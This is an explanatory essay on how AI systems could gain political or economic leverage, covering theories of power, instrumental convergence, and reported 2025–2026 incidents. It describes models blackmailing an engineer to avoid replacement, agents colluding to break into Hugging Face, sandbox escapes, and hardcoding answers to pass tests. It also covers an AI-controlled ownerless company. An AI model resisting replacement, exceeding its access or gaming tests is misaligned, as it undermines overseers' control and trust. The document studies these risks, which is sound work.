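# Influence-seeking AI systems and the conditions under which they could gain political or economic leverage

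## What it means for an AI system to have influence over an institution

An AI system has influence over an institution, such as a firm, court, ministry or school district, when the system's behaviour changes what the institution does. The change may be small, such as the outcome of one application, or large, such as the direction of a budget. Influence can build up slowly through lawful and often sensible purchases, contracts and habits, until a firm or government would struggle to act against the system or the people who control it. Much writing on the dangers of AI concerns sudden events, such as a machine escaping control or a faction using one to seize a state.

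Public bodies are already buying or testing AI tools that help prepare official decisions. Nevada's employment agency has bought a Google-run tool that reads the record of an unemployment appeal and drafts a ruling for an employee to approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The US tax agency is piloting a tool that assembles possible fraud cases before a person decides them, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026).

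Most of the systems discussed here are trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers. Developers adjust these numbers automatically against examples instead of writing rules by hand. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a file store or a payments system, and works through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Part of the training usually works by reward: the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Two models can get the same scores and still behave differently in situations that the training never covered. Misalignment is behaviour that aims at something the developers and users did not intend, where "aims" describes a stable pattern in what the system does and does not imply consciousness. Misaligned systems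 might seek influence because it is useful for many ends, but defining influence does not require settling whether they do.

### Power, influence and leverage

Weber (1922), in *Economy and Society*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. He distinguished power from authority. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has influence over them, but it has authority only if it can give them orders and expect obedience regardless of the orders' content. Like the bank, a software supplier to a government may get its way without having authority over anyone.

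In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount of power as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a given way if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not act. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, the appeal gives the president a power of 0.3 over the Senate. Weber's definition requires a will, but Dahl noted that his measure is independent of A's intent. That makes it useful for AI, where a system may change decisions although nobody wanted the change.

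Influence is the ability to change what a person or institution does. Power, following Weber, also requires a favoured outcome and the capacity to secure it even against resistance. Leverage is influence that comes from being able to withhold something another party needs. In a recent example from American schools, Ortutay reported in *Google will cut off search access for students* (November 2026) that pupils using Google's classroom software would lose the company's search engine unless their school system also opted in to AI. A month later, Ortutay reported in *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* that parents had brought a class action over Google's AI in schools.

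*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) gives the rule that sociologists still use to judge how much leverage such a threat carries: the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A, or P(A over B) = D(B on A). B's dependence rises with the value B places on what A supplies. It falls the more easily B can get the same thing elsewhere, allowing for the expense and effort of switching. B's outside option is what it could still get after ending the relationship. A school that can easily send its pupils to another search engine has little to fear from losing Google's, but one that has built its lessons, accounts and homework around the classroom software may find that software very hard to give up.

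Emerson regarded how the two quantities combine as an empirical question, so his rule gives the direction of each one's effect on power but not its size. Power belongs to a relation, so "X is powerful" is incomplete without saying over whom. Power is also a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse, so an institution can be in another's power for years before anyone uses it. Dependence runs both ways, since a vendor that relies on one government contract to survive has reason to fear the government.

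An actor can influence an institution without making demands of it. Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, described structural power in *States and Markets* (1988) as the power to shape the frameworks within which states, firms and people deal with one another, or "the power to decide how things shall be done" (passage reprinted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies the idea to AI and finds such power in the control of finance, computing infrastructure, cloud platforms and standards. In Herrera's account, a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption.

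Structural power can also operate inside a single office. British officials who decide asylum claims now read AI-written summaries of the claimants' interviews. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked had failed, and that claimants can correct the interview record but never see the summary. The official can still decide either way, but does so based on the facts the summary includes.

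### One benefits agency, three versions

An agency would buy such a tool to save time. Nevada officials said their tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, though human review adds another ten to thirty minutes. Under the contract, nine in ten of the tool's rulings must be correct, as judged by state workers. During testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law.

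A hypothetical benefits agency is several years further along. It bought an AI system to clear a backlog of appeals, and the system now drafts every decision for an official to sign. The agency values the drafts highly because the backlog would return without them. Its alternatives are poor, since most of the staff who could write a decision from the case file alone have left and a rival supplier would need a year to set up. The agency has also begun to refuse more disability claims than the law warrants.

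An AI system is influence-seeking if its behaviour tends to preserve or enlarge its own influence, whether as an end or as a means. Suppose an agency uses a model to draft decisions on disability claims. Refused claimants seldom complain, so refusals produce few recorded errors, and the agency gives the model more work when it sees few errors. If training has left the model with a tendency to draft in whatever way keeps and expands its role, it will tend to favour refusals, even though neither the vendor nor the agency asked for this.

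In another version, the vendor hopes to sell the system to other governments as a way to save money, so it has quietly tuned the model to refuse doubtful claims. Here the vendor is the controller, the party able to decide what the system aims at, and the model does exactly what the vendor wants.

In the last version, nobody directs the outcome. The model misreads one kind of medical form, and officials who used to catch such mistakes now approve most drafts after a glance. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, worried about this drift when he told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." An opinion piece in the same outlet cites lawsuits against health insurers over algorithmic denials, in which a doctor's review reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds. Automated systems can do this kind of harm without being clever or belonging to anyone with a motive. *Deloitte-run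 systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state refused her in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and she needed months to get the mistake reversed.

The agency's dependence and the influence of the drafts are the same in all three versions, since the backlog, the missing staff and the slow rival are the same. An auditor could measure that influence by giving officials the same files with opposite drafts attached. If officials refuse 95 per cent of claims when the draft is a refusal, and 15 per cent of the same claims when it is a grant, Dahl's M is 0.8, regardless of who or what caused the slant. The officials' signatures don't distinguish the versions either. Dahl mentions a company president whose staff comply at once with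 every policy he announces. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had put each policy to him beforehand. The president had formal authority, the legal right to decide, but the head of sales had real authority over the outcome.

The versions differ in their remedies. Emerson listed four ways the weaker side can restore the balance: want the thing less, find other sources for it, make the stronger side value something only the weaker side can give, or close off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by forming a coalition. All four make sense against a scheming vendor, which the agency can also sue. The agency can tolerate slower appeals, keep a second supplier, offer a larger contract, or join with other agencies so that the vendor cannot sell elsewhere.

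If the system is steering the agency's decisions, the last two moves are much less effective, because they work on a party with something to gain or lose from the agency, and the vendor may be as surprised by the steering as the agency is. Switching to a rival's model helps only if its training did not produce the same tendency. The agency needs someone to test the model, retrain it and limit what it can access. If nobody is steering, officials would still sign whatever arrives even if the agency switched to a new vendor with a better model. In that case, the agency can make officials decide cases themselves again, for instance by having them write up a share of the cases before they see a draft.

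Emerson also described what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values until the other side's demands no longer bother it. This looks like a solution, but the weaker party remains just as dependent. Officials who come to regard checking an AI system's work as a formality have done something similar.

Real cases will often be mixed, since a vendor can exploit a habit of signing off that it did not create. Checking whether the slant persists after a change of model, and whether it serves anyone's interest, would help identify the cause. The reporting on the Michigan and Home Office systems points to error and poor checking, with no sign that anyone was steering the results.

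### Persuasion, intelligence and takeover

Persuasion, which changes what people believe or want, is one of several routes to influence. It would fall under what Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, call discursive power, which they distinguish from instrumental power (direct pressure, such as lobbying) and structural power. An official who signs a draft without reading it has not been persuaded of anything about the case, and a school that accepts Google's terms to keep its search engine may still think the terms are bad.

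An AI system's influence over an institution depends on its position, whereas its intelligence is a property of the system itself. Emerson left personal traits and possessions out of his theory because those that matter in one relation may not matter in another. A mediocre model that drafts every appeal in a state has considerable influence, at least over appellants, while a brilliant model that no institution uses has no influence on institutions. Greater ability tends to make a system more valuable and harder to replace, so influence is likely to rise with ability, but a buyer can weaken this link by depending less on the system.

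A takeover is the most extreme form of influence. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the power severely disempowers a majority of people, and it becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The benefits agency is far from meeting these conditions. Its disability claimants are a minority, courts can still overturn its decisions, and a determined government could rebuild the staff in a few years. But Stead and Hobbs list dependence on technology as a mechanism of entrenchment, and the agency already depends on technology to some extent.

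### Does a spreadsheet have influence?

A definition this broad risks including any tool an institution relies on, such as the spreadsheets offices use or the credit scores lenders use. Yet it sounds odd to say that a spreadsheet has influence over a ministry.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes credit scores that banks use to decide on loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the European Union's highest court, held that computing a score already counts as an automated decision about a person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it was far from clear that a score could be a decision. The court relied on the German judges' account that banks nearly always refuse a loan when the score is poor. This is close to Dahl's reasoning, because the answer depends on how far the outcome follows the score, even if the bank has a formal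 right to decide otherwise.

The score changes what banks do, but the influence is not necessarily the score's own. One way to test this is to replace the program while keeping everyone's instructions the same. Two working spreadsheets given the same formulas return the same total, so the spreadsheet contributes only speed to the decision (bugs aside), even if the company that sells it has considerable leverage over offices that depend on it. Likewise, when a fixed formula computes a score, the influence belongs to whoever chose the formula, in this case SCHUFA. But two language models given the same file and instructions will draft some appeals differently, and that difference, which neither the vendor nor the agency chose, is the system's own influence. The boundary is gradual, because a score produced by machine learning also depends partly on details that nobody chose.

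Dahl confined his definition to relations among people, mainly to keep the problem manageable, so applying it to software needs some defence. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers one by treating certain AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. It stresses that this is a claim about function, not personhood. The benefits agency example requires only the smaller claim that the remainder exists and can lean in a consistent direction. A credit formula gives the same answer whether or not the bank is about to drop it, whereas an influence-seeking model that the agency was about to drop would tend to produce drafts that made the agency less likely to do so.

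## How AI systems could come to seek influence

A model could come to protect its place in an institution without anyone designing it to. Training might favour this behaviour because a system that performs well gets more to do. A system with some other goal might gather influence as a means to it. Or training might leave a system with a goal very close to "be the model that people keep using", making influence itself the goal. A controller could also build the behaviour in deliberately, as a secret loyalty. These explanations predict different behaviour in some tests, which matters for interpreting the incidents of 2026.

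### Selection during training

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. Training tries out an enormous number of policies and keeps those that score well. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) points out that once some of these policies understand the world in detail, training could keep one that aims to expand its own influence. Such a policy would score well because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Its scores would look like those of a policy that simply does what the developers intended.

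Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies. He worried that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is one narrow target. He was reassured that training modifies successful policies a little at a time rather than picking policies at random, so a model might already be doing roughly the right thing while its influence-seeking would still be too clumsy to earn a good score. He doubted that this protection would last, because in a more sophisticated model that still understands the intended goal imperfectly, slightly more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better understanding of the goal. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

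One reader objected to the argument that good performance wins influence, citing an AI system in a boat-racing game. The system was rewarded for picking up power-ups, so it did that instead of completing the race properly. The reader asked why it didn't race correctly to fool its developers into leaving it switched on, then collect power-ups forever. One answer the reader considered is that the system's model of the world didn't include developers. That seems right, and it limits the argument to systems that represent the people who score and deploy them. Language models may be among these, since their training text includes a great deal about developers, tests and deployment.

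Christiano expected influence-seeking to be hard to remove once it appeared. If developers give more work to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to gain influence. Checkers also have to understand more than the systems they check. As systems come to understand more than human checkers do, developers will need automated checkers, which will be subject to the same selection pressure.

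In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems first make themselves useful and look harmless. They earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice so that officials consult them more. A few fail conspicuously, as when an automated company disappears with its money. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano called a correlated automation failure. From then on the systems have less reason to behave, because influence after a collapse is worth more to them than good standing before it. He thought this failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when a few failures push other systems outside the conditions they were trained for. He also described a version with no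 collapse, in which military leaders give an order and the systems ignore it.

The argument that AI systems would make a joint break is weaker than the argument that they would quietly accumulate influence. A commenter on the essay noted that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse, and so would have reason to police one another. Every national leader could in theory launch a coup on the same day, and the world might not recover, but this doesn't make it likely. Another commenter replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without especially strong coordination. The first commenter thought a joint break would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies and fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. Quiet accumulation needs no coordination, since each system only has to be useful to whoever employs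 it.

Christiano argues that selection favors patterns that tend to increase their own power and numbers, so they will spread unless something weeds them out. They can do this without persuading anybody. Some readers took "influence" to mean skill at influencing people, and Vox's write-up explained the danger as programs becoming extremely good at winning over people such as investors, engineers and members of Congress. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake and that his choice of word invited it. He counted control of the military as a central example of influence.

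### Influence as a means to other goals

Christiano's argument works even if no system ever reasons that influence would be useful, but an older argument depends on that reasoning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as an early source and quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of the idea. Some things, such as money or staying switched on, help with a very wide range of goals. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, whatever their final goals are. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis, "instrumental" because the agent pursues these things for the sake of something else.

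*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as business strategy or persuasion, they make and carry out plans, and their models of the world represent fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith hypothesizes that such systems have, by default, an incentive to gain and keep power, because it helps them pursue their objectives. He observes that the damage from a crashed plane or a melted reactor stays passive, whereas a system of this kind would work against the people trying to contain it. An agent that runs a benefits agency's whole caseload for months, with access to its budget and its letters to suppliers, comes much closer to this description than a model that reads one appeal and returns one letter, which hardly plans at all.

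Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematics. They describe the world as a finite set of states, in each of which an agent chooses an action that leads to the next state. A reward function, R, gives every state a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time. They measure the power that a state s gives the agent as:

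POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value, so an agent with γ close to 1 values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. V*(s) is the optimal value of s, meaning the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probability. After the subtraction, the future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the fraction at the front rescales these weights to add up to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an agent acting optimally could expect from s onwards if its goal were drawn at random.

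Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the first is a single outcome, in which the agent is permanently off. Behind the second are three outcomes to choose from, and the agent stays on in all of them. The agent remains forever in the outcome it reaches, and it is patient enough that only the reward of that outcome matters. Suppose also that the rewards of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent would choose the second door three times in four, even if it placed no value on survival itself. The agent also has more POWER just inside the second door, where it can expect the highest of three draws, which averages 3/4, than just inside the first, where it can expect a single draw, which averages 1/2.

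The result doesn't depend on uniform draws. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the second door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version for cases where one region of the world contains a copy of another, with the same choices under different names. If a reward function makes the smaller region the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the larger region the better choice. So the smaller region can't be the better choice under a majority of the shuffled versions of a reward function. In their theorems, "most reward functions" means a majority of these shuffled versions.

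Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents which maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid being switched off, because shutdown is usually a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture but do not prove that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

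### Objections from philosophers

Turner and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their results. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, while learned policies are rarely optimal and most real tasks are only partly observable. In one of their examples, the route with the most POWER is not the best route for most goals, because POWER is an average across goals while the theorems count the goals for which a route is optimal. They also did not formalize when an agent that seeks POWER disempowers others. Later theorems dropped the assumption of optimality and required only a method of choosing policies that can be directed toward different goals. Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to frame alignment.

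Thorstad argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might pass up power for similar reasons. The classic argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad finds no good argument for it.

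This objection has less force against gradual influence. A model can slant its drafts so that an agency renews its contract without trying to rule the world, and Thorstad accepts that most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. A system could gain leverage over a ministry just by taking easy opportunities to enlarge its role. The bank robbery is a good comparison when the opportunity involves an obvious wrong, but many ways of becoming indispensable in an office don't involve one.

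Thorstad's objection to counting outcomes is harder to answer. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does things like count sheep. In the two-door example, suppose the first door now leads to five varieties of sheep-counting, while the second still leads to three outcomes. If each outcome is equally likely to be the best, the best one lies behind the first door five times in eight. Either adding harmless states solves the shutdown problem, or a sophisticated agent would recognise the five outcomes as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which is surely right, but it implies that the number of states behind each door was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

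Thorstad also doubts that training produces shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Because one could list any number of crimes against her, most shuffles of his values would favour some crime, but it is no accident that he lacks those values. A capable system trained on reasonably chosen data might be no closer to having such values than he is.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that disempowering people could close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. In his view, nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a troubling way without making substantive assumptions about what those systems want. Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, goes further in *Instrumental convergence is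 incoherent* and suspects that the definition of the thesis is too unclear to have predicted anything.

The best reply to the objection about training is that training goes wrong in predictable directions. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad regards these as the errors of simple systems and expects broad training to make them rarer. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it behaves during a long task that is scored at the end.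 Training pushes systems towards whatever scores well, rather than shuffling goals at random as the theorems might suggest, and some goals match what scores well much more closely than others.

### Fitness-seekers

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses which goals an AI system could develop in training. The term "fitness" comes from biology. A motivation is fit if the behaviour it produces leads the training procedure to keep it. When an action earns reward, the reward strengthens the pattern of reasoning behind the action, and that pattern then shapes what the system does in use. This last effect is called deployment influence. A system could come to aim at any step in this chain, or at something beyond the last one.

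A reward-seeker aims at high reward on the current episode, the stretch of work that shares a single reward. A deployment influence-seeker aims at being selected, and will give up reward if that helps it stay in use. Redwood calls both of these fitness-seekers. A schemer has a more distant goal that deployment influence would help it achieve, and performs well in training only for that reason. All three would get roughly the same scores.

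Redwood gives a reason why fitness-seekers may be more likely than schemers. A schemer must also reason that it should seek fitness only while this serves its long-term goal. That extra reasoning never changes the system's behavior during training, so it might fade or never form. This is an informal guess about how training shapes models, and Redwood says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

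The three would behave differently in some situations outside ordinary training. One is what Redwood calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and watch what it does. A reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, since nothing after the current episode matters to it. A deployment influence-seeker would have reason to decline, because the developers might not deploy it if it accepted.

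| | Reward-seeker | Deployment influence-seeker | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at | High reward on the current episode | Being the system that does the work | A further goal that influence would serve |
| In an honest test | Probably takes the reward | Has reason to decline | Has reason to decline |
| When monitoring a copy of itself | Probably reports misbehaviour | May hide it, in case developers withdraw the whole model | Has reason to hide it |
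| Cost of satisfying it | Often small | Larger, if it aims at the most important work | Possibly control of everything |

Developers who find a reward-seeker will want to train the behaviour away. Redwood warns that this may select for systems that pass the test for other reasons, including influence-seekers. This warning adds a mechanism to Christiano's point about systems that "seem nice". If training keeps producing misaligned models, a developer in a race has to choose between deploying a model with visible faults, training against the warning signs at the risk of hiding them, and falling behind.

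Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the deployment influence-seeker as the kind of fitness-seeker closest to a schemer, though its goal is probably not ambitious enough to motivate disempowering all of humanity. The paper lists four ways any kind of fitness-seeking could still end badly. Systems may do Potemkin work, which looks good where people can check it and is poor elsewhere. Their modest goals may not last if one copy of a model adopts an ambitious goal and passes it to others through shared memory. Other parties may manipulate them, since many fitness-seekers would settle for very little. Finally, a sufficiently capable system may conclude that taking control is the most reliable way to secure even a modest outcome.

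Potemkin work is the most immediate of these for a public body. In Nevada, state workers judge the appeals tool's accuracy, so a fitness-seeking model would aim to satisfy those workers. If they missed any mistakes, it could satisfy them without always deciding correctly.

Redwood also thinks developers could bargain with fitness-seekers, giving them most of what they aim at in return for good behaviour. Satisfying a reward-seeker could take very few resources. The obvious thing to offer a deployment influence-seeker is continued use, but an institution that promises this gives up its ability to drop the system.

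### Tests and incidents

When an AI system does something alarming, it may have been seeking influence, persisting with its task, or trying to get a better score, and often more than one of these explanations fits.

The best-known early tests came from the AI company Anthropic in 2025. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes a scenario from the Claude 4 system card, which describes how Anthropic tested the models before release. Emails told Claude Opus 4 that a new system would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, according to its highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. Each model had a harmless business goal, could send emails unsupervised and had access to sensitive information. The testers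 either threatened to replace the model with a newer version or gave the company a new direction that conflicted with the model's goal. Models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

A model that resists a change of company direction may simply be persisting with the goal it was given. Resisting replacement suggests influence-seeking more strongly, especially if the successor would pursue the same goal, because then replacement would not threaten that goal. But the testers had left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals, so the results show that models can behave like this under pressure and give little idea of how often they would do so in an ordinary office. The models tested are also several generations old.

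More recent behaviour looks mostly like score-seeking. Redwood reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers into their code to pass tests, train on the questions they will be tested on, and play down problems in their work. In the largest incident of 2026, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating without authorisation and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents also seemed to be motivated mainly by the score, since they were trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

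The agents gained access to another organisation's systems to get a better score, not out of a wish for influence. In a loose sense this supports Omohundro and Bostrom, since access was useful for a goal that had nothing to do with power. It also weakens Thorstad's appeal to what models say in conversation, because any of these models would very likely have said no if asked in a chat whether it is acceptable to break into a company to find out how a test is marked.

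Anthropic's own incidents appear to stem from models persisting with a task. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, although a system protecting its own deployment would have had good reason to be more careful.

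A later model did better on a related test. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. The model used outside files or credentials in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). So the behaviour isn't a fixed feature of capable models. However, the new model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, because both a well-aligned model and a deployment influence-seeker would behave well in a test they recognised.

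Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes such incidents seriously but doubts that they are precursors of AI systems overthrowing governments by military force. He is responding to scenarios like one from Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack. In Cotra's scenario, rogue agents come to control an AI company's operations while governments and armies grow fully dependent on its systems, making a seizure of power possible. Steckler argues in his subtitle that seizing hard power is much harder than many suggest. He may well be right, but the dependence in Cotra's scenario could grow without any seizure and would give leverage to whoever or whatever controlled the company.

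On the evidence so far, score-seeking and reckless persistence are common enough to cause real break-ins, while a stable tendency to seek deployment influence remains a hypothesis. Ordinary tests are least able to confirm this tendency, because a capable influence-seeking system would try to do well on them.

### Power-seeking with no chance of success

The argument from usefulness is somewhat reassuring, because a system that seeks power only to serve its goals should not attempt a plan that is bound to fail. Carlsmith has argued that the danger begins well before an AI system could be sure of winning, but the standard scenarios still assume at least a plausible chance of success.

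Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that this assumption may not hold. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and persona selection, in which a model takes on the traits of a character it has learned to portray, can both leave a model with a tendency to seek power that serves no further goal. Models also excel at narrow tasks with a checkable result, such as hacking, but are much worse at judging whether an action would advance a broader plan. Together, these traits could produce a model that successfully carries out dangerous steps in a plan with no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects a period of vulnerability to this behaviour before rational power-seeking becomes a risk. He recommends more attention to option control, limiting what a model can do instead of relying on it to have the right motives or to know when it would lose.

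Taylor supports the case with three illustrative scenarios rather than measurements, and the incidents of 2026 bear on only part of it. The Hugging Face agents show that models can carry out difficult steps their developers never wanted, but not that models tend to seek power for its own sake, since the agents seem to have been after information about their scores. Still, the uneven ability Taylor describes is easy to imagine in an office. An agent about to be removed from its role at a benefits agency might lock staff out of the case files. The agency would restore its backups and remove the agent within days, but no claims would be paid in the meantime.

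## Economic leverage through income, property and hard-to-replace services

A person who starts with nothing can gain economic leverage by earning money, saving it, hiring others and eventually supplying something that customers struggle to get elsewhere. An AI system could in principle take the same route. In late 2026, AI systems already do some of the work in each step, but people and companies own the money and property and employ the staff. A system can still become hard to replace without owning anything, but most of the resulting leverage goes to the company that supplies the system.

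### Earning an income

Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, tests AI agents by having them run real businesses. Its Stockholm café opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Andon gave the agent $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee blamed the limit on how much text the model can consider at once, which makes it lose track of old orders. By May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café,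 still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that six months later most days still brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

Andon's San Francisco shop, run by an agent called Luna that uses Anthropic's Claude, has also lost money. Luna started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left by September, according to press reports collected in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Sales were far below the cost of running the model, and people still had to approve Luna's decisions. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

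An earlier experiment came closer to covering its costs. In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius stocked and priced goods for small shops in the company's San Francisco, New York and London offices. The first phase had lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent records of its customers and of what it had paid for stock, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also installed a second agent as chief executive, but thinks the business may have made money in spite of it. The second agent cut discounts by about 80 per cent but approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

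These results mainly measure competence. Even a thriving café has little leverage over customers who can go to another one, and Andon Labs would own the profit. The losses are also not a reliable guide to how later systems will perform. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, but Claudius was doing better by December. A steady surplus would matter much more if the agent could decide how to use it.

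### Holding property

To own property in its own name, an AI system would need legal personality, the capacity to have legal rights and duties. Companies have it, so they can own buildings, sign contracts and be held liable for harm, although they cannot vote. Idaho ruled out legal personality for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee to the list and counts bills in twelve states altogether.

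Utah's law stops courts and government bodies from recognising anything nonhuman as a legal person, including AI, lakes and plants, Fox News reported. A Missouri bill would also keep AI systems out of corporate roles and bar them from owning property. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from decision-making roles in companies, according to Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill's sponsor wants courts to blame the person responsible and not "some machine that somebody hid behind."

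*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* calls such bans premature but acknowledges an argument on each side. Legal personality might give agents an incentive to behave safely, since they would have property to lose. It might also let them accumulate resources lawfully and concentrate power.

A ban on legal personhood for AI systems may not stop one from controlling property, because a company could own the property for it. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), by the law professor Shawn Bayern, describes how. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of company owned by its members, and becomes its only member. The founder writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, committing it to do whatever a program decides, then puts in some money and resigns. If the company survives without members, it is a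 legal person with no owners, and the program controls what it buys, sells and signs.

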